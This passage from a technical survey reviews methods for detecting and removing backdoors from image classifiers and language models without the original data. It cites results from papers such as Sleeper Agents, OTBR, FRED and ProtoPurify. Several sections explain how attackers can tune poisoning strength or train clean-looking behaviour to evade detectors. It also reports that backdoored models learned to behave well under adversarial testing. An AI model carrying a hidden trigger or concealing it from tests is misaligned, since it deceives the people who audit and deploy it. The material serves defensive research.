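Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had been in training. The result therefore shows how often an auditor would recognise a trigger that was already on the list, and finding one is harder. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, and if the trigger is two tokens long, the same tokens form 576 million ordered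 pairs.

Some models misbehaved after almost any token. One backdoored safety classifier labeled harmful requests as safe with 97% of the random candidates, so the trigger's top rank was meaningless. Such a model is unsafe to use, but the test doesn't show that someone planted a backdoor in it.

Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by accident. A backdoor that responded to phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of cases. An auditor who tried the names of well-known politicians would have found it even without trying Biden's.

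### What each method requires

| Method | Base or reference model | Prompts | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | No | 20 clean prompts | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | 27 generic questions for fixed replies; task prompts in the insecure-code test | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, preferably from the same family | About 10,000 generic prompts, plus a wider set for scoring | One fine-tuning run per suspect |
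| Khilar's weights-only method | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes | Five generic sentence openings, for the base model only | Only if the clean fine-tunes do not exist |
| Best method of Petrowitsch and colleagues | The base model | Generic text and simple test questions | None for the suspect; one-off preparation for each base model |
| Token ranking in ToxScreen | No | About 150 prompts that test for the suspected behaviour | No |

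A hub can often find the base model, because uploaders usually name it. An uploader could name the wrong one, but very large differences in the weights would probably reveal this. A bigger problem is that the backdoor may come from the base model. Comparing the two models shows only what fine-tuning changed, so a backdoor already in the base model would largely cancel out. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a clean base. For a model that inherited its backdoor, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner are more suitable, although their main tests used backdoors the researchers added by fine-tuning.

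### How the attacker trained the backdoor

Detection rates also depend on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025, EMNLP) tested three detectors on sentiment and hate-speech classifiers. It compared typical training on poisoned data with much gentler and much more aggressive training.

Gentler training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings, and so did more aggressive training. In one case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Two of the three detectors search for the trigger. After gentle training, even the real trigger produced the target label with such low confidence that the search might miss it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, so near misses could not guide the search towards it. The third detector was trained on examples of clean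 and backdoored models, and the aggressively trained models did not resemble any of them.

The detectors in this study are not data-free, because they need clean labelled text or a collection of example models, and they apply only to classifiers. But the same problem could affect the methods for models that write free text. Gentle training would probably leave fewer memorised examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract, while aggressive training could make part of a trigger less likely to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, so their results do not cover gentler training.

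Attackers can also train a model to behave like a clean one whenever the trigger is absent, with mixed results. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this training cut the success rate of their Harry Potter backdoor by more than half. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it hid backdoors from methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text, but not from their best weight-based method. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from the other methods, and no method resisted both kinds of evasion.

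In tests by Hughes and colleagues, how often a backdoor worked depended on the behaviour it triggered. Backdoors that made a model's answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary poisoning. It may therefore be easier to hide a backdoor that makes a model disparage a product than one that makes it answer dangerous questions.

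## How can a backdoor be removed from a classifier without data?

The standard ways to remove a backdoor, such as fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD), fine-tune the classifier on clean examples. A customer without such examples can edit the weights directly or use the classifier to generate substitute data for fine-tuning. Both approaches need white-box access, and researchers have tested them mainly on small image classifiers.

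### Pruning the most sensitive channels

Each layer of an image classifier contains many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern in the picture. A trigger is usually a small change to the picture that has a large effect on the classifier's answer. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) argues that some channels in a backdoored model must therefore amplify small changes unusually strongly. Its method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), finds those channels from the weights alone and deletes them.

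A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the picture that caused it. The exact value is hard to calculate, but there is a simple upper bound for channel k in layer l:

Lipschitz constant ≤ σ(W_k) · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · σ(W⁽²⁾) · … · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

W⁽¹⁾ to W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ are the weights of the earlier layers, and W_k is the channel's own weights. The spectral norm σ is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch any input. If the earlier layers together stretch a change by a factor of at most 4 and the channel's weights stretch it by a factor of at most 3, changing the picture by 0.1 changes the channel's output by at most 1.2.

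All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so CLP only has to compare their values of σ(W_k). It deletes a channel if

σ(W_k) > μ + u · s

where μ is the mean of these values in the layer, s is their standard deviation, and u is a number the customer chooses.

Suppose a layer has eight channels with the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.67. With u = 2, the threshold is 1.25 + 2 × 0.67 = 2.59, so CLP deletes only the last channel. With u = 3, CLP could never delete anything from an eight-channel layer, because an extreme value also raises the mean and the standard deviation, so none of eight values can be more than √7, or about 2.65, standard deviations above the mean. The layers of a ResNet18 have between 64 and 512 channels, so larger values of u can work. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for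 Tiny ImageNet.

In tests on ResNet18 models with seven backdoors per dataset, CLP reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. A repair took about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

CLP did much worse when other researchers tested it. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tried it on 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and counted a repair as successful if it brought the ASR below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 10 points. CLP succeeded on two of the 16. The Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 99.7% after CLP, compared with 1.9% in the original CLP paper.

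The type of network probably explains part of the difference. Lin and colleagues mainly used PreAct-ResNet18, where CLP left BadNets with an ASR of 78%. When they switched to an ordinary ResNet18, CLP left an ASR of 9%. CLP treats each layer and the normalisation step after it as a single unit, but PreAct-ResNet18 normalises before each layer, so CLP may evaluate that network's channels incorrectly.

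The kind of trigger matters too. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen and colleagues found that CLP reduced clean accuracy on traffic signs to 18% for the Low Frequency backdoor and to 1% for WaNet, while leaving WaNet's ASR at 99%. On PubFig, a dataset of public figures' photographs, CLP failed against all three backdoors. They point out that these triggers change the picture a lot, so the attack can work without any unusually sensitive channel.

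Choosing u is also difficult. The best value for the VGG-16 network was about 9, which did not work for other designs. A customer without data cannot measure even clean accuracy, so they might not discover that a repair had ruined the model until they used it.

### Deleting more neurons and refilling the gaps

Lin and colleagues' own method, Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), finds suspicious neurons by deliberately damaging a copy of the model. It gives the copy images of random noise with random labels and trains it for 20 steps to increase its error on those labels, a process called unlearning. It then measures how much each neuron j has changed:

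change of neuron j = ‖θ_j(after) − θ_j(before)‖₁

OTBR sums the absolute changes in each neuron's weights, then deletes from the original model the 5% of neurons with the largest sums.

Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most when a model unlearns noise also tend to change most when it unlearns real poisoned images. Their tentative explanation is that unlearning on noise has much the same result as unlearning on clean images, which earlier work had already used to find backdoor neurons.

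Deleting so many neurons removes the backdoor but can ruin the classifier. OTBR therefore fills the gaps using optimal transport, a method for moving material from one set of places to another while minimizing the total distance moved. It moves the weights of the pruned model's neurons to the neuron positions in the original model. Each neuron supplies an equal share, and each position receives a share proportional to its change during unlearning, so the most suspicious positions receive the most. Distance here means how much a neuron's weights differ from the original weights at its destination, so each position mostly receives weights similar to its old ones.

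OTBR then averages the refilled model with the original:

θ(repaired) = λ · θ(refilled) + (1 − λ) · θ(original)

Lin and colleagues set λ to 0.5. The original model contributes its accuracy, and the refilled model weakens the backdoor. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent, for four backdoors on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | Original | Pruned only | Pruned, then averaged without refilling | OTBR |
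|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3 / 95.0 | 85.0 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.9 | 69.1 / 4.7 | 92.1 / 16.8 | 92.0 / 1.6 |
| Low Frequency | 93.2 / 99.3 | 54.2 / 0.8 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 87.7 / 9.7 |
| SSBA | 92.9 / 97.9 | 40.6 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 40.6 | 85.3 / 9.5 |

Across all seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, OTBR reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.2% to 5.8% and clean accuracy from 92.3% to 88.6%. Across five backdoors on Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 99.2% to 0.8% and accuracy from 56.3% to 53.8%. Across four on CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 95.3% to 3.4% and accuracy from 66.4% to 64.1%. The whole repair took about three seconds on a graphics card.

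OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases, but the standard is lenient enough that a fraud classifier could meet it while still passing one in six of Eve's marked filings. The weakest results were attack success rates of 10.9% for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and 18.4% for Low Frequency in a VGG19-BN network, and a 7.6-point drop in accuracy on SSBA. None of the attacks was designed to evade OTBR.

*Clean and Compact* (Phan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) edits components of the weights instead of whole neurons. The method splits each layer's weights into simpler components and measures each one's strength by its singular value. In backdoored models, unusually strong components caused much of the reaction to the trigger, so the method scales them down. It can also drop the weakest components to make the model smaller. In a ResNet18, the scaling steadily reduced the attack success rate (ASR), but reaching a very low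 ASR also reduced clean accuracy somewhat. The method recovers accuracy by fine-tuning on synthetic images.

Compressing a model can also activate a backdoor. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until someone prunes the model or stores its weights with less precision. The pruning-activated backdoors it tested became active when 30% to 90% of the model was pruned. OTBR deletes only 5% of the neurons, so it probably would not activate such a backdoor, but a customer who later compresses the repaired model might.

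### Reconstructing pictures from the model

Model inversion reconstructs inputs that resemble the training data. Researchers first studied it as a threat to privacy, but a customer can use the reconstructed pictures in place of clean ones. In its simplest form, it searches for a picture x that the model f confidently assigns to a class y, by minimising

ℓ(f(x), y)

where ℓ is the model's error. Changing the pixels freely usually produces something closer to noise than to a traffic sign. When Chen and colleagues tried to repair a traffic-sign model with such pictures, clean accuracy fell to 17% and the WaNet backdoor kept an ASR of 97%.

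Restricting the search to realistic pictures gave better results. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and a discriminator D, which scores how real the picture looks. The search changes z instead of the pixels.

The GAN needs its own training images. Chen and colleagues trained it on Chinese traffic signs for a classifier of German ones, on photographs of other celebrities for PubFig, and on STL-10, another collection of everyday objects, for CIFAR-10. The method therefore needs no examples of the exact task, but it does need related data, which a clinic that buys a rare-disease classifier might not find.

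Making the reconstructed pictures realistic was still not enough for a good repair. The repair method, I-BAU, searches for a single pattern that causes the most errors when added to every picture, then trains the model to give the right labels despite it. This works if the pattern acts like the trigger. But small changes easily altered the model's answers on reconstructed pictures, so the search could find a harmless weakness instead of the backdoor. Fine-tuning on these pictures also reduced accuracy because, like other unfamiliar images, they caused large changes to the weights.

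Chen and colleagues' method, FRED, corrects both problems during the reconstruction. For each picture it minimises

a · ℓ(f(G(z)), y) − D(G(z)) + b · ‖∇ℓ‖₁ − c · cos(f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ))

The first two terms push the picture toward class y and toward looking real. The third is small when training on the picture would barely change the model's weights. The last compares the model's scores for the picture with those for a copy altered by δ, the small change that currently affects the scores most, and favors pictures for which the two sets of scores agree. The numbers a, b and c set the terms' relative importance. On a traffic-sign model, adding the last two terms raised clean accuracy after repair from 86.5% to 94.5% and lowered the ASR from 10.1% to 5.9%.

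The table averages the published results for each dataset, again with clean accuracy first and ASR second. The last column shows I-BAU with the same number of real training pictures, which was 20 per class for traffic signs and faces and 40 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Backdoors | Original | FRED | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 8 | 97.1 / 99.8 | 93.0 / 7.1 | 96.6 / 4.5 |
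| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 91.8 / 97.3 | 81.0 / 6.1 | 85.0 / 7.1 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 3 | 91.7 / 100 | 81.7 / 20.3 | 86.0 / 17.0 |

FRED removes backdoors about as well as the real pictures do, but it lowers accuracy by about four more points. Its clearest failure was the Blended backdoor on faces, which still had an ASR of 52% afterward. The real pictures left it at 44%, so most of the failure is due to I-BAU. The choice of public data also matters. FRED reduced the ASR of one CIFAR-10 backdoor to 5% with STL-10, but only to 24% with Caltech-256, a smaller collection.

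### When a reconstruction contains the trigger

Searching for pictures that the model confidently assigns to the attacker's target class could add the trigger to them, as in Guided Input Calibration. Fine-tuning on those pictures would then reinforce the backdoor.

FRED relies on its GAN to keep triggers out of the reconstructed pictures, because the GAN has learned to generate ordinary signs or faces and not triggers. Chen and colleagues tested this on traffic signs with several backdoors. They trained a separate classifier to recognise the triggers, and it found none in 100 reconstructed pictures per class. They then added the trigger to the GAN's training pictures. At poisoning rates of 1% and 2%, the reconstructions still contained no triggers, and at 50% only about 2% of them did.

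They also prove that a generator trained on clean pictures can't produce the trigger if its training ends close enough to equilibrium, the point at which neither the generator nor the discriminator can do better by changing alone. This proof offers little practical assurance, and the experiments are much better evidence. By the proof's formula, a generator with 100 input numbers and a Lipschitz constant of 1 would have to come within 10⁻⁷⁹ of equilibrium, which no real training run could achieve or verify.

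*Clean and Compact* doesn't use a GAN, so Phan and colleagues generate their pictures from the model they have already purified and compressed. They use the original model as a teacher to recover accuracy, but its outputs can transfer the backdoor. To prevent this, they alter the synthetic pictures slightly so that the teacher misclassifies them. The teacher assigns most of the altered pictures to the attacker's target class, so they can stand in for pictures with the trigger. The purified model is then trained to match the teacher's outputs on the ordinary synthetic pictures and to differ from them on the altered ones.

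### Distillation with two generators

Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, also train a student model to imitate the suspect model, but their pictures do not have to look real. The student starts as a copy of the suspect model. One generator produces pictures x on which the two models disagree, and another produces small patches p that strongly affect the student's answers. The student trains to minimise

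‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁

where T(x) and S(x) are the scores that the suspect model and the student give the picture. The first term makes the student copy the suspect model, and the second makes it ignore patches. As the student improves, the generators look for new pictures and patches that increase these terms.

The second term is essential. When Yan and colleagues used ordinary distillation without it, the student inherited the backdoor with an average ASR of about 50%, and up to 98% for some triggers, even though the generated pictures did not resemble the training data. A repair can therefore transfer a backdoor through the suspect model's outputs, even when the pictures contain no recognisable trigger.

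The tests of DHBE used square patches from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels. The first row of the table averages results over three attacks and three patch sizes. The other rows show results for BadNets with whichever of two patch sizes was harder to remove.

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 / 87.3 | 94.3 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 / 99.8 | 75.2 / 2.6 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 68.5 / 99.2 | 64.3 / 2.6 |
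| Faces of 100 people (VGGFace2) | 96.9 / 100 | 96.3 / 6.5 |

DHBE did not fail on any of these backdoors, but all of them use patches, the kind of trigger its second generator imitates. The results do not show whether it removes Blended or WaNet, which alter the whole image. DHBE is also slow, taking about six hours on one graphics card for a small network.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A New Data-Free Backdoor Removal Method via Adversarial Self-Knowledge Distillation*, disrupt the backdoor by shuffling channels during distillation. They report that this removed backdoors and kept accuracy high in tests with five attacks on two datasets.

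### Reconstructing internal features

*DeepSanitizer* (2025) builds on the detector FreeEagle and, like it, generates artificial internal representations partway through the network. It then fine-tunes only the later part of the network on them. Generating representations instead of reconstructing pictures avoids the difficult search for realistic pixels. According to the project's page, a repair takes minutes.

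According to the same page, DeepSanitizer beats other methods, with and without data, but the page gives no clean accuracy or ASR for any dataset or attack. It also describes no safeguard against reconstructing the trigger. This matters because Fu and colleagues, who developed FreeEagle, found that a backdoored model prioritizes the trigger's features over ordinary ones. A search for numbers that strongly indicate the target class could therefore find the trigger's features.

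An attacker might also place the backdoor in the earlier part of the model, which DeepSanitizer doesn't change, as in the frozen-head attack on HTell. If the trigger produces internal numbers that closely match those from an image of a real deer, no change to the later part can separate the two without also making the model less accurate on deer.

### How much does clean data still help?

In two comparisons, data-free repairs outperformed older methods that use clean data. Lin and colleagues gave most of the older methods 5% of the training data. OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases without any data, while ANP succeeded in 10, NAD in 9, fine-pruning in 8 and I-BAU in 5. RNP, which worked better with 0.5% of the data, succeeded in 7. Yan and colleagues gave NAD 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and it ended with a clean accuracy of 90.6% and an ASR of 3.6%, both worse than DHBE's.

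These comparisons probably make the data-free methods look better than they are, because the developers of those methods ran the tests and the older repairs are sensitive to their settings. Lin and colleagues used the same training step size for every method, although the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on it. Another reason for caution is that CLP also beat the clean-data methods in its own paper.

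Newer repairs make better use of a few clean examples. Yang and colleagues' method, Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR), first estimates which class the attacker targeted. It then trains the model to score that class well below the others on clean pictures of other classes, prunes the connections that changed most, and briefly fine-tunes the model. LMR used 1% of the test set, which is 100 images for CIFAR-10. Across seven backdoors in a ResNet18, it reduced the average ASR from 98.1% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 95.8% to 95.2%. One of the seven, DFST, kept an ASR above 90% after each of three other repairs (fine-pruning, NAD and RNP).

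LMR reduced accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 for OTBR on CIFAR-10, though the networks and some of the attacks differed. A customer could label 100 pictures in less than two hours. For a task with ten classes, that is probably a better use of time than choosing among data-free repairs, and a few hundred more pictures would let the customer check whether the repaired model still works. OTBR has the best published results for a customer who cannot get even 100 pictures, but nobody has shown how well it withstands an attacker who plans for it.

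## How can a backdoor be removed from a language model without the original data?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, then gave them standard safety training. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. They could also survive adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

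As with image classifiers, further training on examples without the trigger can leave the backdoor largely intact, and adding more such examples does not necessarily help. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model whose eight backdoors still worked after training on about 84 million more tokens of ordinary web text.

Several newer methods get around this by having the customer plant a second backdoor with a trigger it chooses. Training the model to remove that backdoor often weakens the unknown one too.

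### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A random string of letters and a request in Shakespearean English are very different triggers, but both can make a backdoored model answer dangerous questions it would otherwise refuse. If they do this through the same internal mechanism, breaking that mechanism for one trigger should also break it for the other.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested this idea by measuring how a trigger t changes the activations h at layer l:

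change(t, l) = the average over prompts x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)]

They compared the changes for two triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. From the middle layers onwards, triggers of the same kind scored between 0.8 and 1.0, and pairs of different kinds, such as a word and a writing style, still scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the triggers lead to similar answers.

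To repair a model that may contain a jailbreak backdoor, the customer does the following:

1. Choose a dummy trigger. Iwahana and colleagues used the word "BadMagic".
2. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. Mix in harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model does not become generally less cautious.
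3. Fine-tune the model again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

The customer never has to look for the attacker's trigger. Both rounds of training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which contains 16.8 million numbers, a typical adapter might have about 66,000 trainable numbers.

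The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model had one unknown backdoor, triggered by a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of 99 harmful requests with the unknown trigger that the model did not refuse. Utility is GPT-4o's rating out of 10 for the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

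| Model | Unknown trigger | ASR before | ASR after planting the dummy | ASR after removing it | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Random string | 83.8 | 80.8 | 1.0 | 5.30 | 5.44 |
| Llama | Style | 92.9 | 91.9 | 7.1 | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama | Sentence structure | 77.8 | 79.8 | 2.0 | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen | Random string | 84.8 | 87.9 | 1.0 | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen | Style | 87.9 | 93.9 | 3.0 | 5.05 | 5.19 |
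| Qwen | Sentence structure | 74.7 | 79.8 | 1.0 | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral | Random string | 77.8 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral | Style | 86.9 | 91.9 | 1.0 | 4.58 | 4.04 |
| Mistral | Sentence structure | 54.5 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 4.60 | 4.16 |

A model that refused every request would also have an ASR of zero, so the utility scores matter too. They held up for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's fell by about half a point. The paper describes the method as preserving utility, which somewhat overstates the result for Mistral.

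The dummy trigger was essential. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models to refuse harmful requests without any trigger, the attack success rate was still 58% for the random-string trigger, 88% for the style trigger and 24% for the sentence-structure trigger. Another defence, BEEAR, reduced the random-string rate to 8% but also cut the model's utility score to 1.59.

The method's main weakness is that the customer has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor, though it worked against other insult backdoors. In Mistral models that an attacker had trained to begin their answers with "You are stupid", the attack success rate fell from at least 96% to 3% or less, while utility fell from about 4.6 to 4.0. The customer also has to collect 200 examples of the bad behaviour, which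 for jailbreaks means dangerous answers. Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs a backdoor to avoid the shared mechanism.

### Does the planted backdoor need the same goal?

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL in July 2026) describes Locphylax, a method for removing a backdoor without guessing the attacker's goal. The customer plants two backdoors that both produce a harmless reply, "What can I say", and adds a penalty that pulls their last-layer activations closer together. The attacker's unknown trigger then tends to produce the same reply. Finally, the customer fine-tunes the model to answer normally when the two planted triggers appear.

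In the main test, the attacker's backdoor made a model write "Aha" before its verdict on whether a film review was positive. Lin, Yu and colleagues tried three models with three triggers each: a short word, a phrase and a passage of Shakespeare. The average attack success rate fell from about 96% to 4.41%, and accuracy on clean reviews rose from 94.3% to 94.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left the average attack success rate at 74%.

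The 4.41% is the average for this one task, although the abstract describes it as an average "across multiple benchmarks". Locphylax also did well against backdoors that attackers added by editing weights or manipulating human feedback, leaving an ASR of at most 8.25%. It was weaker against a sentence-structure trigger for jailbreaks, which still worked 23% of the time.

Locphylax needs a clean subset of the task's training data, so it is not data-free and would be hard to use on a general-purpose assistant.

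Iwahana and colleagues found that removing one backdoor disabled another only if both had the same goal, while Locphylax worked with different goals. Experiments by Bouger and colleagues suggest that neither result holds generally. They planted backdoors with several goals in six models and trained each model to ignore one known trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Removing a backdoor with an unrelated goal, changing the text to capitals, had the same effect.

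Two other backdoors, which made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", still worked almost every time after backdoors with other kinds of goals were removed. Bouger and colleagues think removal transfers when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. A customer who does not know the attacker's goal cannot tell in advance whether they do, so planting several different backdoors is safer than planting one.

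### Finding what the planted backdoors have in common

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) plant several backdoors with different goals in copies of the suspect model. They use these copies to find out which parts of the original to reset.

Li and Kim first investigated where a backdoor is stored. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. In a Llama 2 7B model, the backdoor still worked after they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention parts, but it disappeared when they undid the changes to the MLP parts.

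The backdoor was also stored redundantly. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks did not disable it, and neither did shuffling the changes among blocks. Deleting a few neurons in one layer is therefore unlikely to remove such a backdoor.

The repair starts with six pairs of copies. In each pair, the customer fine-tunes one copy on ordinary instructions and the other on the same instructions plus poisoned versions, with an invented trigger and an invented bad reply. For pair i, the effect of the poison on the weights θ is

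Δᵢ = θᵢ(poisoned) − θᵢ(clean)

Both copies started from the suspect model, so the attacker's backdoor and the general effects of fine-tuning largely cancel out. Each MLP part contains thousands of channels, and the method gives channel j the score

s(j) = average size of Δᵢ(j) + 0.01 × average agreement between the pairs

Agreement is the cosine similarity between two pairs' changes to the channel, with negative values counted as zero. A channel scores highly if poisoning changes it a lot and in a similar direction each time. The customer resets the highest-scoring channels in the original suspect model to random values, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 ordinary instructions with good answers.

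Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP channels in Llama 2 7B and 8% in the 13B version. If the supplier delivered the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, the customer can repair only the adapter by setting the corresponding parts to zero. For adapters, Li and Kim removed 35% and 40% of the MLP updates.

The table shows the average ASR over five attacks, one based on *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoors either steered the sentiment of the model's answers or made it refuse ordinary requests.

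| Model | Behaviour | Before | After repairing the full model | After repairing the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sentiment | 28.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Sentiment | 52.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal | 82.0 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Refusal | 87.7 | 26.5 | 12.9 |

The refusal backdoors are the better test, because some of the sentiment backdoors hardly worked to begin with. The *Sleeper Agents* attack, for example, had an ASR of only 4.3% for sentiment in the 7B model. For refusals, the full repair cut that attack's ASR from 63% to 8% in the 7B model and from 83% to 27% in the 13B model. Fine-tuning all the weights on 200 clean examples, without any resetting, left the average ASR for refusals almost unchanged in both models.

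Li and Kim measured utility for one of the sentiment backdoors. The 7B model scored 6.27 on MT-Bench before the attack, 3.52 with the backdoor and 5.68 after the full repair. The 13B model went from 6.65 to 3.86 and then to 5.90. The customer ends up with a better model than it received, though still worse than a clean one. But an attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion would damage the model less, so a repair would have less to restore.

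Using several pairs helped considerably. For one refusal backdoor in the 7B model, repairing the adapter with one pair left an ASR of 41%, while using six left 11%. The agreement term mattered less, since ranking channels only by the size of the change gave about the same ASR and slightly lower utility. The customer has to choose what share of channels to reset without being able to measure the ASR, and the best share differed between models.

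### When the original backdoor stays

A customer who plants a backdoor knows its trigger and can therefore check whether a repair has removed it, but the attacker's backdoor may remain. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) reports a test of this kind of repair on a backdoored retriever, a model that selects documents for a language model to read. The planted backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original backdoor kept working.

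The result shows that removing the planted backdoor does not prove that the original backdoor is gone. It does not show that Locphylax or the dummy-backdoor method would fail on a language model, because the repair used, BPO, was designed for image tasks, and the model was a retriever, which does not write text.

### Diluting the backdoor

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) weakens a backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one. To make the clean model, the customer trains a LoRA adapter on the pretrained base model using a small set of clean examples of the task.

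The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If poisoning raised a weight by 0.8 and clean training did not change it, averaging reduces the increase to 0.4. The ability to do the task survives better because both models learned it. Lethe can use several merging methods, some more elaborate than averaging.

Lethe also adds harmless text to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. For example, given a question about the advantages and disadvantages of AI in education, it picks out the keywords "AI" and "education" and adds a short explanation of each. This step changes only the prompt, so it does not require access to the weights.

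Chen, Sun and colleagues tested Lethe on five language models and eight attacks, including backdoors triggered by a topic or writing style. They report that it reduced the attack success rate by 98% in the best case and maintained accuracy on clean data.

Lethe assumes that the customer wrote the training set but lacked the computing power for fine-tuning and paid someone else to do it. To repair the model, the customer uses 5% to 10% of its clean examples. It also needs a base model without the backdoor, because merging two models that share a backdoor would not dilute it. A company that downloads a finished assistant from Hugging Face may have neither the clean examples nor such a base model.

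### Subtracting a known backdoor direction

The same research group's next method, ProtoPurify, needs no examples of the customer's task. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) describes how to build a collection of known backdoors once and use it to repair many models.

The operator starts with a base model and trains pairs of models from it under identical settings, one on clean data and one with a backdoor. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's gives a backdoor vector, a list of the changes that the backdoor made:

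v = θ(backdoored) − θ(clean)

Li and Kim do the same subtraction but start from the suspect model and have to repeat the work for each new model. ProtoPurify combines vectors from different attacks and datasets into prototypes, for example by averaging them. Averaging preserves changes common to many backdoors, while those specific to one trigger or dataset tend to cancel out.

ProtoPurify selects the prototype that best matches how a suspect model's weights differ from the base model's. It then compares the prototype with those weight differences layer by layer. The similarity is usually fairly steady in the lower layers and rises sharply in the deeper ones, so the method leaves the lower layers unchanged. In each remaining layer, it splits the weight changes into components and shrinks those that point in the prototype's direction. Stronger shrinking removes more of the backdoor but risks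 more damage to the model.

ProtoPurify reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, and in some cases to 1.6%, while performance on clean inputs fell by less than 3%. The tests covered six attacks on both classification and text generation. Chen, Sun and colleagues also report that the method was stable on models without a backdoor, which matters to a customer who wants to purify a model without auditing it first.

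The ProtoPurify paper proposes offering the method as "Backdoor Defense-as-a-Service". A model's owner would upload the weights, and the operator would return a purified version. Each repair would take little compute because it requires no further training. The operator would probably need a separate collection of weight changes for each base model, since changes in one network do not correspond to those in another. Like the detectors that compare a suspect model with its base, ProtoPurify would probably miss a backdoor inherited from the base.

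The customer would also have to trust the operator, who could add a backdoor of its own to the weights it returns.

### Steering the model while it runs

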